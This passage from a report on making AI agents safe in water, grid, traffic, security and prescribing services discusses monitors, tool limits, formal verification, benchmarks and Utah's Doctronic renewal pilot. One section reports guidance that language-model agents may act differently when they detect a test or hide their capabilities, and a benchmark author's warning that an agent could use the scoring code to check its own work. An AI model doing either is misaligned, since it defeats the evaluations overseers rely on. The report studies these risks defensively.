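A traffic signal's conflict monitor works on the same principle. It sets the signal flashing if crossing movements get a green light together, so the signal controller can be as complicated as the city likes. Lamps change almost instantly, so this monitor can act once a conflict occurs, whereas the tank monitor has to act minutes ahead. It responds the same way whatever caused the conflict, so it can protect drivers from an AI agent's errors as well as from a faulty timing plan.

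The monitor's guarantee holds only if an engineer has correctly listed which traffic movements conflict and the agent cannot alter the monitor. An error in the list could allow a dangerous pair of green lights. An agent that could edit the list could remove the protection, by accident or under an attacker's influence.

### What fixed limits miss

A signal plan can be free of conflicts and still cause harm. Suppose an agent shortens the average journey by giving the main road long green lights, and an ambulance gets stuck in the queue on a side street. The conflict monitor would not intervene, because no two crossing movements are green together. City officials care about ambulance delays, but no limit covers them.

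The tank's limit has a similar gap, because an agent could let the tank run dry without ever breaking the rule against overflow. Engineers can add a minimum level, and perhaps a limit on how long water may stand before it goes stale, but each addition covers only a harm that someone foresaw. Al-Refai and colleagues count such gaps in the specification among the main hazards of complex autonomous systems, alongside failed components. A limit can even encourage risky behaviour. An agent that saves money by filling the tank when power is cheap might hold the water at 7.9 metres every night, which the rules permit. The tank would then spend hours close to the level at which a single sensor fault could flood the site.

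In some fields, engineers cannot define a forbidden state precisely enough to build a monitor for it. Dai and colleagues distinguish structural constraints, such as capacity or the conservation of flow, from semantic ones, such as preferences and fairness. Hospital triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, involves both. Software can guarantee that an agent never assigns two patients to one bed, but not that it puts the right patient first, because either order is permissible and the harm depends on who turns out to be sicker.

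Deciding which computer to isolate is harder still. Isolating a computer is right if it is infected but harmful if it is not, and a monitor has no more reliable evidence of infection than the agent already used. There is also no safe default, since leaving an infected computer connected can do harm too. A hospital can still forbid the worst single actions, such as isolating an intensive-care server without approval, but all other decisions depend on the agent's judgement.

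### Limits for language-model agents

Engineers can still restrict a language-model agent in ways that resemble these monitors. They can give it narrow tools, check each action against written rules, and have it prefer steps that someone can reverse or that expire soon. The table shows how these limits might look for two of the agents.

| Kind of limit | Prescription agent | Security agent |
|---|---|---|
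| Narrow tool | Renews a listed drug at the last dose; has no field for a different dose | Disconnects office computers; has no access to firewalls or clinical servers |
| Rule check | Refuses a renewal if the record shows a drug that interacts with it | Refuses to disconnect the last working server of a pair |
| Reversible or short-lived step | Renews for 30 days at a time | Reconnects the computer after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends the isolation |

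The narrow tool gives the firmest guarantee. A tool with no field for the dose cannot change the dose, whatever text the model produces. This holds even under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. But the guarantee fails if the agent has another way to change the dose, such as running general commands on the pharmacy's computer.

Rule checks depend on accurate and complete records. A rule against renewing a certain drug during pregnancy won't stop the renewal if the pregnancy is missing from the record, just as the tank monitor won't work if its sensor sticks. Rules that check one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. An agent might close an outpatient clinic by disconnecting forty office computers, even if the rules allow it to disconnect each one. A cap of five computers an hour would prevent that, but it would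 also slow the agent's response to a real malware outbreak on forty machines.

Reversible steps also have drawbacks. Automatic reconnection limits the damage from a false alarm, but if the alarm was correct and no analyst responds in time, it puts an infected computer back on the network. A 30-day renewal limits how long a mistake can last, but it makes patients come back more often.

These controls rarely have the kind of proof that a Simplex monitor has. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed agents in power systems, vehicles and robotics, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and found little integration of formal verification with runtime monitoring in any of the four fields.

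### The falling cost of proving software

Every monitor, rule check and narrow tool that runs as software can contain bugs, and a bug in the monitor can make the whole design fail. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property, can rule those bugs out, but until recently it took too much work for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. A machine-checked proof shows that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do what their specification requires for every input. That work took 20 person-years.

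AI has sharply reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and Claude had to patch some libraries before the proof could succeed. The properties are narrow. For example, one result shows that certain single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multiple threads, and it doesn't establish that the library's answers are correct.

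A month later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went beyond memory errors. It reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging protocol, down to the machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Readers still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions on which the proof rests. The work took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). When the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, the system proved that the altered versions were insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that the work covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, that Signal's earlier verification had sped it up, and that Google did not disclose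 the cost.

An unreliable AI can do this work because a small, trusted program checks every proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. Much like Simplex, this arrangement puts a trusted check around an unproven agent. But rejecting a proof only takes more computing time, whereas wrongly refusing a prescription can harm a patient.

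Cheaper proofs could make the software around an agent much more trustworthy. A water company could prove that its monitor orders the valve to close at every reading of 8 metres or more, and a pharmacy could prove that its renewal tool sends only the last dose on record. Few operators would have paid for years of expert work to get either proof. ETV Bharat reports that the DeepMind researchers hope to extend their approach to medical devices and power-grid software, though the published proofs concern general-purpose libraries and a messaging protocol.

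The hard part is now deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, warn that a valid proof can be about the wrong thing. When researchers asked leading models to write formal descriptions of existing systems, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. In another test, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model added the condition that x is a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false claim became provable. A proof about a pharmacy tool could likewise be valid but not apply in practice if it assumed that every patient's record was complete.

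Even a proof of the right property doesn't show that the agent's judgement is sound. If the agent decides to renew a prescription for a patient whose kidneys can no longer cope with the drug, a flawless renewal tool will still send exactly the dose on record.

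## Tests in simulated grids, hospitals and networks

Nobody can prove that an agent's judgement is sound, so developers have to test it, and most start in simulations, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated power grid can black out a thousand times in an afternoon. Testers can also expose an agent to a storm or a ransomware attack that it might not meet in years of ordinary service. Strictly, however, the results apply only to the simulation, and there is limited evidence on how well they carry over to the real world.

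### From simulator to shadow running

Testing an agent that schedules pumps for a water company would usually start in a simulator, a program that calculates how tank levels and pressures respond to each command. A simulator may represent a typical water network, whereas a digital twin represents a particular one. The company updates the twin with readings from its own sensors, so it would reflect a main that burst last month.

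The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers wire a real controller to a simulated plant that runs in real time. *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017) describes a version for controllers in which the two exchange signals of no more than 10 volts. The controller has the same delays and software faults as it would at the pumping station, and engineers can expose it to conditions that nobody would risk on a live network. Security researchers have a rough equivalent, the cyber range, where they can use real attack tools to break into a network of virtual machines running real operating systems.

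Shadow running tests an agent on real data from the live service, while software records the agent's decisions without carrying them out. A prescription agent could work through a clinic's requests for a month while doctors decide them as usual, and reviewers could compare the two sets of decisions. This removes the simulator's assumptions, but it doesn't show what the agent's choices would have led to. If the agent would have started a pump at 2 a.m. and the operator didn't, the tank level at 3 a.m. reflects the operator's choice, and the agent's next decision starts from that level. Shadow running therefore suits prescriptions, which are mostly separate cases, better than pumps or traffic signals.

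Most published tests use simulators or stored data. Thapa and colleagues point out that researchers often assume that evaluation happens offline in a controlled environment, while operators run continuous services that leave only short windows for testing.

### Power grids

The best-known grid tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which ran annually from 2019 to 2023. An agent has to keep a simulated transmission grid working as demand and renewable generation vary. It does this mainly by switching lines and changing connections inside substations, which reroutes power more cheaply than paying generators to change their output. The usual score is how long the grid keeps running.

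*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports tests on the small grid from the first contest, which has 14 substations and 20 lines. Each run lasted up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks. With no intervention, the grid survived for 10.5% of that time on average. A strong agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward, reached 91.8%. The best agent also searched ahead through possible sequences of actions, as a chess program does, and reached 98.43%. It did best with the simplest reward, which depended only on whether the grid survived. With one reward that combined several goals, survival fell to about 56%.

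These figures somewhat overstate performance because they average the best point that each training run reached. Real transmission networks also have thousands of nodes. Survival is a crude measure of safety because the simulator allows temporary overloads. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) warns that an agent can therefore earn a high score while passing through locally unsafe states.

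Language-model agents have so far faced shorter engineering problems. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 46 cases on each of two simulated grids. In each case, the standard calculation of the grid's power flows fails to find a solution because the grid has too little voltage support, and an engineer then has to work out which settings to change. The models generally solved more cases as agents, which could try a change, look at the result and try again, than as chatbots, which had to submit all their changes at once. Teams of agents cost more than single agents without consistently doing better.

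A case could count as solved even if some voltages were outside the normal range, though Mansutti and colleagues reported those voltages separately. They also ran each combination of model, set-up and case only once, so the results don't show how often the same agent would solve the same case again.

The best agents have little room left to improve on simpler problems. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) tested agents on 41 types of task, from calculating short-circuit currents to restoring supply after a fault, and the strongest scored close to the maximum. But the programs that checked their answers used compact formulas and simplified models instead of a full grid simulator. Some of the tests may also have been wrong. Trashchenkov treated any task that every agent failed as a sign of a faulty test, which led to the discovery of a bug in the scoring software.

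### Traffic signals

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning have often beaten conventional traffic signal timing in simulation, but most studies tested them under the conditions they had trained in. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulation and tested them in a second, altered one that represented the real street. They built ten simulated road networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China.

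The tests altered the sensor readings, the way signals carried out commands, the movement of traffic and the goals the city set. Performance fell in all four cases, and delays in carrying out commands reduced it most. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, but the signals took 20 to 60 seconds to respond, by which time the queues had changed.

This was also one of the easiest problems to fix. Methods that predicted traffic at the moment the signal finally changed recovered most of the loss. No method worked everywhere for the mismatches in sensors, traffic and goals. When sensors failed, even the best correction sometimes left traffic slower than no correction. A city therefore can't assume that a fix that worked elsewhere will work on its own streets.

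The simulations also leave out much of what makes an intersection dangerous. Al Rafi and colleagues modelled vehicles but no pedestrians. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) used real traffic counts and the layout of an intersection in Kuwait, but assumed that every driver obeys the signals. A simulator like this can estimate delays, but not how many drivers will run a red light because a new timing plan has kept them waiting.

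### Patient records

In simulated medical record systems, agents can look up results and place orders without affecting patients. An early one, *MedAgentBench* (2025), has 300 tasks written by clinicians and more than 700,000 records from 100 patient profiles. Most of the tasks take one step, such as finding a laboratory value. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI, the second version of MedAgentBench added tools for calculation and a memory that stores new instructions after each failure. Differences in scores between the two versions therefore reflect these additions as well as differences between models.

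*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks. It adapts 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, with altered, de-identified records from Stanford's hospitals. For each case, an agent had to find the relevant history, decide what to do, place the orders and write the note, which took 27 tool calls on average. An agent completed a task only if it passed every checkpoint. In May 2026, the best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks on one try. Stronger models have appeared since. The study compares models only with one another, and a doctor might miss some of the same checkpoints under such strict grading.

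GPT-5.5 rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion. More often, it had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. About a fifth of its failed checkpoints concerned actions. In these cases, the agent usually wrote the correct order in its note but never placed it. In a real hospital, the next doctor would read in the note that the patient had started a drug, though nobody had ordered it.

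### Computer networks

The CAGE contests test cyber-defence agents in simulation, as the power-network contests test agents for grids. In the fourth contest, a team of agents defends a simulated company network against a scripted attacker and loses points when users can't work or the attacker causes damage. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the contest using two published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, that other researchers treat as standards for comparison.

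When the same defender faced the same 100 simulated attacks again, with only its own random choices changed, its average score moved by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries on the contest's leaderboard. The simulator also deducted a point each time a defender gave the order to restore a computer, a penalty missing from the contest's published reward tables. This penalty accounted for 41% of the points KEEP lost and most of the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

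Rice and colleagues then changed the attacker to one that took control of computers faster and spent more of its time disrupting them. Both defenders lost about six times as many points as before. Real attackers also change their methods, so the original score is weak evidence of how either defender would do against them.

IBM's ITBench tests agents on faults in IT systems. Agents resolved 11.4% of its scenarios about keeping services running and 25.2% of those about security compliance (Jha et al., 2025). In May 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a version in which agents diagnose faults from stored data. In one task, users could not reach a website, and the agent had to trace the fault through alerts and logs to a network rule that blocked all traffic to the site's front end. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first on this version,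 with 47%. Longer investigations did not necessarily help, because models lost points for naming extra causes.

The two versions set different tasks, so the rise from 11.4% to 47% is not a reliable measure of progress. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) distinguishes tests on frozen data from tests in which an agent can change a running system, and places the original ITBench in the second group. An agent that uses stored data to find the cause of a fault has not shown that it can repair the fault without breaking something else.

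### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If tries are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of single tries will succeed on all of eight tries only about 43% of the time (0.9^8). Researchers call the chance of succeeding on all of k tries pass^k, and the chance of succeeding at least once pass@k. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends reporting pass^k for grid agents, since an agent with a high success rate on single tries may still be too inconsistent to trust.

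*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) measured both on 507 simulated business tasks, with 20 tries at each. On the medical tasks, each model had three tries.

| Test | Model | One try | At least one try | Every try (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 3 tries | GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, 3 tries | Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 20 tries | GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% |
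| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 20 tries | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | – | 46.9% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 20 tries | Kimi-K3 | – | 93.9% | 17.6% |

The tries are not independent, because some tasks are much harder for a model than others. GPT-5.2 completed 44 of the 507 business tasks on every try, 77 on none, and the other 386 on some tries but not others. If the tries were independent, GPT-5.5 would succeed on all three about 10% of the time instead of 28%, and GPT-6 Astra would almost never succeed on all 20.

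Asking an agent again won't help with tasks it always fails. If those tasks have something in common, such as a patient with kidney disease, staff can send them to a person. Another try might help with tasks the agent sometimes completes, but only if there is a reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Kimi-K3 completed nearly 94% of the tasks at least once. That is valuable to an engineer who can test each answer in a simulator, but much less so to a clinic, which can't try twenty prescriptions on a patient to find one that works.

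*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why the same agent succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next. Successful runs of a task tend to use tools in a similar way. Across 11 families of models, failing runs tended to drift from that pattern gradually rather than fail because of a single early mistake. If that is right, software could watch for the drift and intervene before the run fails.

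*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents' reliability had improved less than their accuracy. It also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although the most capable models broke rules less often.

### Leaving the simulator

Agents can perform worse even when they are moved only from one simulator to another. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved trained attack agents between simulated networks. Agents that won 60.5% of the time in the simulator they had trained in won 45.2% after the move, though their performance did not drop where the two simulators were closely matched.

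*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test of defenders, from Sweden. Agents trained in a simulator defended a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time. An automated attacker tried to take over machines while simulated office workers sent emails and opened files. The agents could shut a machine down or cut it off from the rest of the network, but both actions carried a penalty, as did every machine the attacker controlled. One of the two trained agents had also encountered false alarms in training.

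| Defender | Average cost, attacker on the most direct route | Average cost, attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| No defence | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 13,205 | 14,270 |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing resulted in a lower cost than using any of the automated defenders, because they shut down so many machines unnecessarily. Many of these shutdowns were reactions to ordinary office work. Without the simulated workers, the better agent's average cost was only 3,214. It was trained with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each type of attack step, but the rate was 3.3% on the test network with workers present.

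The human operators were much better at ignoring false alarms, but there were only five of them. Three faced the direct attacker and two faced the other. The ranking also depends on the costs the designers assigned. Nyberg and colleagues calculate that, against the direct attacker, the agents would have been worth using only if successful attacks had cost about 30% more. Even this test did not use a live network, and the office workers followed scripts.

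Unforeseen events and people's reactions are especially hard to simulate. Even after 30,000 simulated days without a failure, an agent could still fail every time on a kind of day that the simulator cannot produce. Operators who distrust an agent may switch it off during a crisis, the situation in which they have had the least practice at running the service without it, and a nurse may work around an agent that asks too many questions. Liu and colleagues leave tests with simulated patients and doctors to future work.

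### Behaviour that changes under test

All these tests are based on the assumption that an agent will behave in service as it did in the test. In their May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Developers optimise agents to do well on important tests, and an agent may learn to act differently in situations that resemble a test. The guidance adds that some AI systems have hidden their true capabilities or intentions.

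If an agent is careful only when it detects a test, 30,000 clean test cases show only that it is careful during tests, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Simulated hospitals and networks may be easy to recognise, since nobody phones to complain and the records may have odd dates. The concern applies mainly to language models. A grid controller that receives only the loads on 20 power lines has very little information it could use to recognise a test.

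ASD's ACSC and its partners advise testers to vary the test conditions, including when the evaluation takes place and whether other agents are present, and to test at several levels of autonomy. They also recommend sampling many answers to the same prompt to reveal the full range of an agent's behaviour, and continuing to evaluate the agent as its access grows.

Shadow running makes a test harder for an agent to recognise, because the data are real. But an agent that works in steps may notice that its actions have no effect, for example when a computer it has just isolated keeps sending traffic. A prescription agent that handles each request once and never learns the outcome would have fewer clues that it is being tested.

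Trashchenkov warns that an agent with access to a computer's files could find the scoring program and use it to check its own work, and that telling it not to look is no safeguard. The benchmark therefore runs each agent in a sealed environment that contains neither the scoring code nor the answers.

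## Trials and pilots with patients

Medicine has stronger controlled evidence than city services or cybersecurity, though little of it concerns agents that act alone. A clinic sees thousands of separate patients, so researchers can randomly choose which of them get a new tool and compare the two groups' outcomes. A utility usually runs a single network and can't put an agent in charge of only half a power grid. Medicine also has decades of practice with randomized trials because regulators have long required them for new drugs.

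### How medicine tests a tool on patients

In an outside validation, researchers who did not build a model run it on their own hospital's records and count what it gets right. This is quick and puts nobody at risk, but it can't show whether the model's warnings would have changed anyone's treatment. A before-and-after study compares patients treated before a hospital introduced the tool with those treated afterwards. A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or whole clinics at random to groups with or without the tool, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. In a supervised pilot, which usually has no comparison group, the tool handles real requests while a clinician checks its decisions.

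Researchers have used several of these designs to test models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many American hospitals adopted a model from Epic, which makes software for hospital records. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients and found in 2021 that it performed substantially worse than Epic had reported. Later studies examined other models in use. At five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system, patients whose clinicians responded promptly to an alert died less often than those whose clinicians did not. Emergency departments at the University of California San Diego had fewer sepsis deaths after introducing a model than before.

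Neither of the later studies was randomised. Staff may respond fastest on well-run wards, where patients would do better anyway, and San Diego may have improved care in other ways when it introduced the model. Still, both studies counted deaths, whereas the Michigan study could only count correct and missed warnings.

### Two narrow systems that act alone

Automated insulin delivery is probably the closest thing in medicine to a pump controller. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts an insulin pump without human approval. Randomised trials have found that people using these systems spend more of the day within a healthy glucose range than people who adjust their own pumps. The trials could be fairly short because glucose responds within hours and the sensor records it continuously. Engineers can also program the system to cap the dose and stop delivery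 when glucose is falling, and the patient can return to manual control.

Autonomous eye-screening software checks the retina for damage from diabetes. A clinic assistant photographs the eye, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. American regulators authorised the first such system in 2018, after a trial in primary care clinics compared its results with experts' readings of more detailed images. The software screens for only this disease and does not prescribe treatment. If the photographs are too poor to read, the clinic can refer the patient to a specialist, so the patient still gets care, though this may use an appointment that wasn't needed.

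A prescription renewal lacks the rapid feedback of an insulin pump and the agreed right answer of an eye test. A drug that no longer suits a patient may take months to cause harm, and two competent doctors may disagree about whether to renew it.

### A language model beside the clinician

In most trials in everyday care, language models have only given advice. In 2025, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI compared visits with and without an AI assistant for the clinician. The assistant checked the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes, but the clinician decided what to do. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors in the visits with the assistant. The study found no statistically significant difference in whether patients felt better afterwards.

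Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit could easily be too small to detect. Many of the errors the assistant prevented might also have been harmless. Either way, the study supports using an assistant that a clinician can ignore, but it provides little evidence of what the same model would do if it had the authority to prescribe.

### How the Utah pilot works

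Utah planned from the start for the AI to act alone. Since January 2026, residents have been able to pay $4 to renew a prescription through Doctronic, a company that also runs a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. The state's AI office can suspend certain rules for companies that want to test a product, and its terms for this one are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". Under the company's plan, a renewal goes through five steps:

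1. The patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks the patient why they take the drug, how well it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the drug calls for.
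4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The AI may renew prescriptions only for the 192 drugs on an attached list. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Some of the listed drugs, such as melatonin and vitamin E, are mild enough to buy without a prescription. Others can kill if a doctor prescribes them wrongly, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

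The main clinical evidence in Doctronic's application was a study, which its founders helped to write, comparing its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%, so the two disagreed about the illness in about 95 cases but about the treatment in only four. Matching treatment plans is therefore a lenient test, at least for the kinds of illness in that sample. Urgent care also differs from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years, where the question is often what has changed since the last prescription.

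### How many renewals doctors check

The signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients across the whole pilot, with no minimum for any drug or class, which resolves the conflicting reports about the 250 reviews. In Phase One, a doctor reviews every renewal for those patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase Two, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the AI has sent it. In Phase Three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

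The state may be applying a stricter test in practice. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to complete at least 250 renewals in all nine drug classes before it could leave Phase One. The drug list does have nine classes, and the agreement lets the office's director amend the company's plan in writing, but the signed text contains no such amendment.

The stricter test would matter most for the smallest class, five drugs that prevent blood clots, but doctors would have to check at least 2,250 renewals to meet it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. The reports show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. At that rate, 2,250 renewals would take nearly three years, but the pilot's agreement runs for one year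 and can be extended only once, by up to another year.

The monthly checks in Phase Three are much weaker than the earlier reviews. Suppose the AI issued 1,000 renewals in a month and ten of them were dangerous. Doctors who reviewed a random 5% would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten, and about a 35% chance if they reviewed 10%. A year of these checks would probably reveal the problem, but most of the affected patients would already have taken the drug.

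### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as complications or overdue laboratory tests. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

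A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The percentages translate roughly to the following numbers per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
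| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved on the information available | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Overly cautious | 87 |

The AI and the first doctor therefore made the same choice in about 85% of all cases. The 22 renewals that neither doctor would approve are the most worrying group, because in the later phases the AI would have sent them to a pharmacy before any doctor saw them. They weren't necessarily dangerous, since a doctor might ask for a blood test and find it normal.

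The figure of 97% is higher than a fair comparison would give. Only renewals that the first doctor had questioned went to a second, so the extra review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 655 that the first approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. To test that properly, two doctors would have to judge the same random sample without knowing what the AI or the other doctor had decided.

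Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, so they have an interest in the result, although they did question one renewal in eleven. The state has since begun an independent review, and Nonalgorithmic reports that the state has recruited ten volunteer clinicians for it. In 13 of the renewals reviewed by September, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI.

Those nine-month figures also leave unclear what happened to the patients who dropped out. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals from 2,317 requests. If it had recommended renewal for 72% of all requests, it would have approved nearly 1,700, so the 72% probably covers only requests that reached a clinical decision. Some of the other patients may have asked for a drug that wasn't on the list or given up partway. It matters whether they got their medicine elsewhere, because a main argument for the pilot is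 that people go without drugs when renewals are hard to get.

### Agreement with doctors and harm to patients

Doctronic has publicly reported no adverse events. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, and the company's analyses rated the risk in the disputed cases from none to "minor-to-moderate". But a doctor had to authorise every renewal in that period, so if the AI recommended a dangerous one and the doctor stopped it, no injury would have been recorded. The absence of injuries is therefore evidence about the AI and a doctor working together, and in Phase Two a doctor no longer checks the prescription before it goes out.

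Agreement has a different weakness, which is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the doctor and the AI could agree and both be wrong. Nonalgorithmic quotes a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the Utah board in June that agreement rates don't by themselves establish safety. It wanted evaluators to check whether the system misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or treats disadvantaged groups worse.

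When the doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor may also be the one who is wrong. For example, a tired doctor may approve a renewal that the AI rightly questioned. Only the patient's later health can show who was right, and the pilot has not yet measured it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its status report that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Its evidence was anecdotal, such as praise for round-the-clock service and support in several languages.

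A randomised trial could measure the benefit with a manageable number of people. Suppose 30% of patients who renew in the usual way run out of their medicine during the year, and the AI service would cut that to 25%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rare harm would take far more patients. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious injury under the usual system and two in 1,000 did under the AI, each group would need about 23,500. Utah could plausibly run the first trial, but even a large health system would struggle to run the second.

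Comparison with ordinary care matters because ordinary prescription renewals are not always reviewed carefully. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that doctors covering for colleagues often work through queues of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients without access to their earlier records. The office concedes, however, that a full medical history matters most for long-term illnesses, which are the kind the pilot deals with.

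The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free video visit before renewing any prescription. It decided against this, partly because by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that the software encourage patients to share their records and ask those who decline why.

Part of its argument was that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes the thyroid hormone levothyroxine and the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, and doctors use blood tests to prescribe both safely. The same memorandum proposes that patients have blood results on file before renewing apixaban, and soon after a first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone. These safeguards are sensible, but they would be unnecessary if the list excluded every drug that needs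 monitoring.

### The medical board's demand to stop

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and they argued that every refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects and possible interactions. Patients who keep refilling without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. At a meeting in March, the board's chair, Alan Smith, had told officials that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

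The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that a licensed doctor was reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met the usual standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. KUER noted that the letter did not give those experts' overall conclusions.

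The state's main argument defends Phase One well, but the board's concern about refills without reassessment applies mostly to later phases. The American College of Physicians made this distinction more clearly. It acknowledged that doctors were still reviewing the decisions, but asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that the five-member board of AI specialists overseeing the programme included no doctors.

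The dispute changed the pilot. The state set up a joint working group with the medical board, and its May memorandum took up several concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly. It proposed removing flecainide from the list and asking patients about bleeding before each blood thinner renewal. It also called for changes to terms of service meant to limit the company's liability. The state's slides to the board list one drug as removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

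### The October 2026 expansion

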